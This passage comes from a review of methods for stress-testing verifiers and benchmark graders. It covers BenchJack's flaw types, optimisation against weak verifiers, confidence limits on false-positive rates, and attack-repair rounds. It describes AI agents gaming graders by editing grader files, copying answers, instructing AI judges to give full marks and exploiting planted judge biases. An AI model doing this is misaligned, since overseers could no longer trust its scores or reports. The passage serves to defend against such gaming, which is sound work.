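The exploit must run the benchmark the official way and can use only information and actions available to a model under test. This rules out editing the final score. It also prevents most false alarms, since a suspected flaw is given little weight until an exploit has obtained an undeserved score.

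BenchJack's list has eight types of flaw, which Wang and colleagues drew from past cases of cheating.

| Flaw | What an agent could do |
|---|---|
| The agent and the grader share an environment | Alter a program that the grader will use |
| The answers are within reach | Copy them from a file or website |
| The grader runs code from the agent | Submit code that changes the score |
| An AI judge reads the agent's text without safeguards | Tell the judge to award full marks |
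| Text matching is too loose | Include the expected keywords without an answer |
| The scoring rules have gaps | Meet an easier condition instead of doing the task |
| The grader trusts results that the agent can influence | Change reported test failures into passes |
| The agent has unnecessary permissions | Use them to reach the grader or the answers |

On nine of the ten well-known agent benchmarks that BenchJack audited, a single exploit earned nearly full marks. On the tenth, AgentBench, it earned less than 90% because the benchmark combines very different tasks. Most of the 219 flaws that BenchJack found affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. Shared environments were among the less common flaws but also among the most damaging, because one exploit then worked on every task that shared the environment.

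AI systems can search proof checkers in the same way. People have used Claude to find seven bugs in the kernel of Rocq, a proof assistant older than Lean, and Patrick Hulin found one in Lean's kernel with GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of these bugs are more serious than others. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that Hulin's bug needed a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and a program in that position already had simpler ways to get a bad proof accepted. The bug still needed fixing, but a builder can use the initial statement of what submitters can alter to decide which bugs to fix first.

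A search by AI misses any flaw that the model isn't capable of finding. BenchJack was also best at finding flaws that affect a whole benchmark. A grader can be well protected against tampering and still have tests that miss wrong behaviour, so it also needs either a search for wrong patches that pass, like Rajan's, or stronger tests, like those of SWE-ABS.

### Optimise against the verifier and keep a better one aside

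The closest test to adversarial use is to optimise outputs against the verifier and also score them with a better verifier, which must not influence the search. If the first verifier's score rises while the better verifier's score stalls or falls, the search has found an exploitable error. Many of the training experiments and overoptimisation studies described earlier used this design.

A builder can stress-test a verifier before any expensive training by running small optimisers against it. Ray used two. One repeatedly varied the best-scoring answer templates, and the other used reinforcement learning to choose among templates. When the loose arithmetic verifier provided the reward, it gave the first optimiser a score of 97%, but the strict verifier accepted only 15% of the same answers. When the strict verifier provided the reward, both scores were 76%. The second optimiser produced a similar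 gap. Both optimisers chose among prepared templates, so the experiment shows that the loose verifier's errors are easy to exploit but doesn't measure how often a language model would discover them.

The better verifier can be slow and expensive, because it only needs to judge a sample. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 verifiers for robots and finds that the ones people can frequently and cheaply consult tend to be the least trustworthy. A person watching a robot can judge most directly whether it has done its task, but cannot watch every attempt in a training run. Human judgment is therefore better suited to occasional checks than to providing the reward.

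It is hard to decide how long to run the test. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers planted eight biases in AI judges and trained models against them. The models learned to exploit six of the biases within 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. A 50-step test would have missed all six. The researchers also had an AI agent examine the training runs without seeing the judge, and it flagged all six runs with exploitation.

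The main weakness of this method is that the better verifier may share the reward's errors, as the "gold" judge described earlier did. The better verifier also loses its independence if developers try many training runs and keep the one it scores highest.

### What a clean result means

Suppose a builder draws 300 wrong answers at random and the verifier rejects them all. If its false-positive rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For p = 1% that chance is about 5%, so the builder can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no more than about 1%. In general, n random trials without a failure give a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the false-positive rate. A builder would need about three million trials without a failure to show that a verifier accepts fewer than one wrong answer in a million.

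The calculation assumes the trials are independent. If the 300 answers are repeated attempts at a few problems, they contain less information. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which answer checkers' errors had a correlation of 0.53 among eight answers to the same problem. If false positives cluster as strongly, then by the formula Kohli applied to AI judges, each group of eight is equivalent to about 1.7 independent answers, and all 300 are equivalent to about 64. The upper limit then rises from 1% to nearly 5%. Testing one answer to each of 300 problems is therefore better than testing eight answers to each of 38.

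The limit also applies only to cases from the same source as the sample. A builder who tested Xin's three-stage verifier only on off-by-one answers to problems with small numbers would have put the false-positive rate below 0.3%, but for numbers of 10,000 or more it was 100%.

Hand-written tests and AI searches do not give an error rate, because they are not random samples. The official Lean kernel rejects all 97 invalid proofs in the Arena, which shows that it has none of the faults those tests check for, but not that its false-positive rate is below 3%. A search that finds nothing shows only how much effort failed to find a fault.

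A stronger searcher may still succeed, as the newer of Rajan's two attacking models did. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, 13 leading models attempted tasks that involve using software tools, with the same kind of grader, and exploited it at rates from 0% to 22.3%. A builder who had tested the grader only with a model at 0% would have seen no problem.

### Whether attack and repair converge

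When a search finds a fault in the verifier, the builder repairs it and searches again. This should eventually make the verifier hard to fool if each repair leaves fewer faults, but the process may never end if each repair just replaces one fault with another.

Wang and colleagues tested this by having a coding agent repair the benchmarks that BenchJack had broken. After one round, almost none of the original exploits worked. But when BenchJack attacked again, it found new ones, and only four of the repairs had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable.

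AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-Bench Pro held up better than the other benchmarks, and had features such as strong separation between agent and grader and predictable scoring. After up to three rounds of attack and repair, BenchJack could exploit fewer than 10% of their tasks, and none in WebArena or OSWorld. The other benchmarks had basic design faults, such as running the agent and the grader in the same process. Wang and colleagues argue that these benchmarks need a redesign because small code changes can't fix such faults.

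This is good evidence that repair can work, but the same system made every attack. A score of zero means that BenchJack could no longer find an exploit after three rounds. A different attacker might still find one, just as Rajan found wrong patches that passed SWE-Bench Pro's tests even after Dan and colleagues had repaired those tests.

Experience with the board game Go is less encouraging. KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human, misjudges groups of stones that form a ring, and researchers had trained opponents to win by exploiting this. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: training on positions that contained the attack, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat all three. Most of the successful new attacks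 were variations on the ring strategy.

A Go program resembles a verifier in that it has to judge positions an opponent has chosen to mislead it. Similarly, a new search could still fool the retrained AI judges described earlier.

The difference probably comes from how many attacks a repair can block. If a grader reads its results from a file that the agent can edit, moving the file out of reach stops every attack that depends on editing it. A trained judge learns from examples, so repairing it may not protect against attacks that differ slightly from those examples. The study of graders for tool-using agents supports the part of this explanation that concerns ordinary programs. When the researchers repaired graders of this kind, the rate of exploitation fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the agents completed as many tasks as before.

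A builder can test for convergence by keeping one method of attack, or one strong model, out of the repair rounds. If the repaired verifier also withstands attacks from that method or model, the repairs probably fixed more than the exploits that prompted them. The builder should also run correct work through the verifier after each round, because a verifier that rejects everything would withstand every attack.

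### What to report

Gupta and Joshi found that studies of training rarely describe a verifier in enough detail for others to reproduce its errors, and they propose a standard list of things to report. Combined with the recommendations by Ray and Xin and the limits of the methods above, it suggests that a report on a verifier should state:

- the verifier's name, version and settings, and the software it runs on
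- what it should accept, including the permitted formats
- what submitters can see and alter, and how many attempts they get
- how the testers obtained correct and wrong work, with results for each category
- the numbers of false positives, false negatives and missing verdicts, with a margin of error where the sample was random
- for a verifier used in training, its error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end, and a trusted score beside the reward
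- the strongest search that anyone tried, how long it ran, what it found and whether anyone repeated it after the repairs

For example, a report might state that an answer checker rejected all 300 wrong answers in a random sample from one model, each to a different problem. In fuzzing, it accepted 4 of 120 wrong answers, and all 4 had more than five digits. A named AI model found two exploits in 1,000 attempts, and none in another 1,000 after the checker was repaired. A reader who plans to check single answers from the sampled model can rely on the random sample, but one who plans to use the checker to train a stronger model for 100,000 attempts would learn that nobody has tested it under those conditions.
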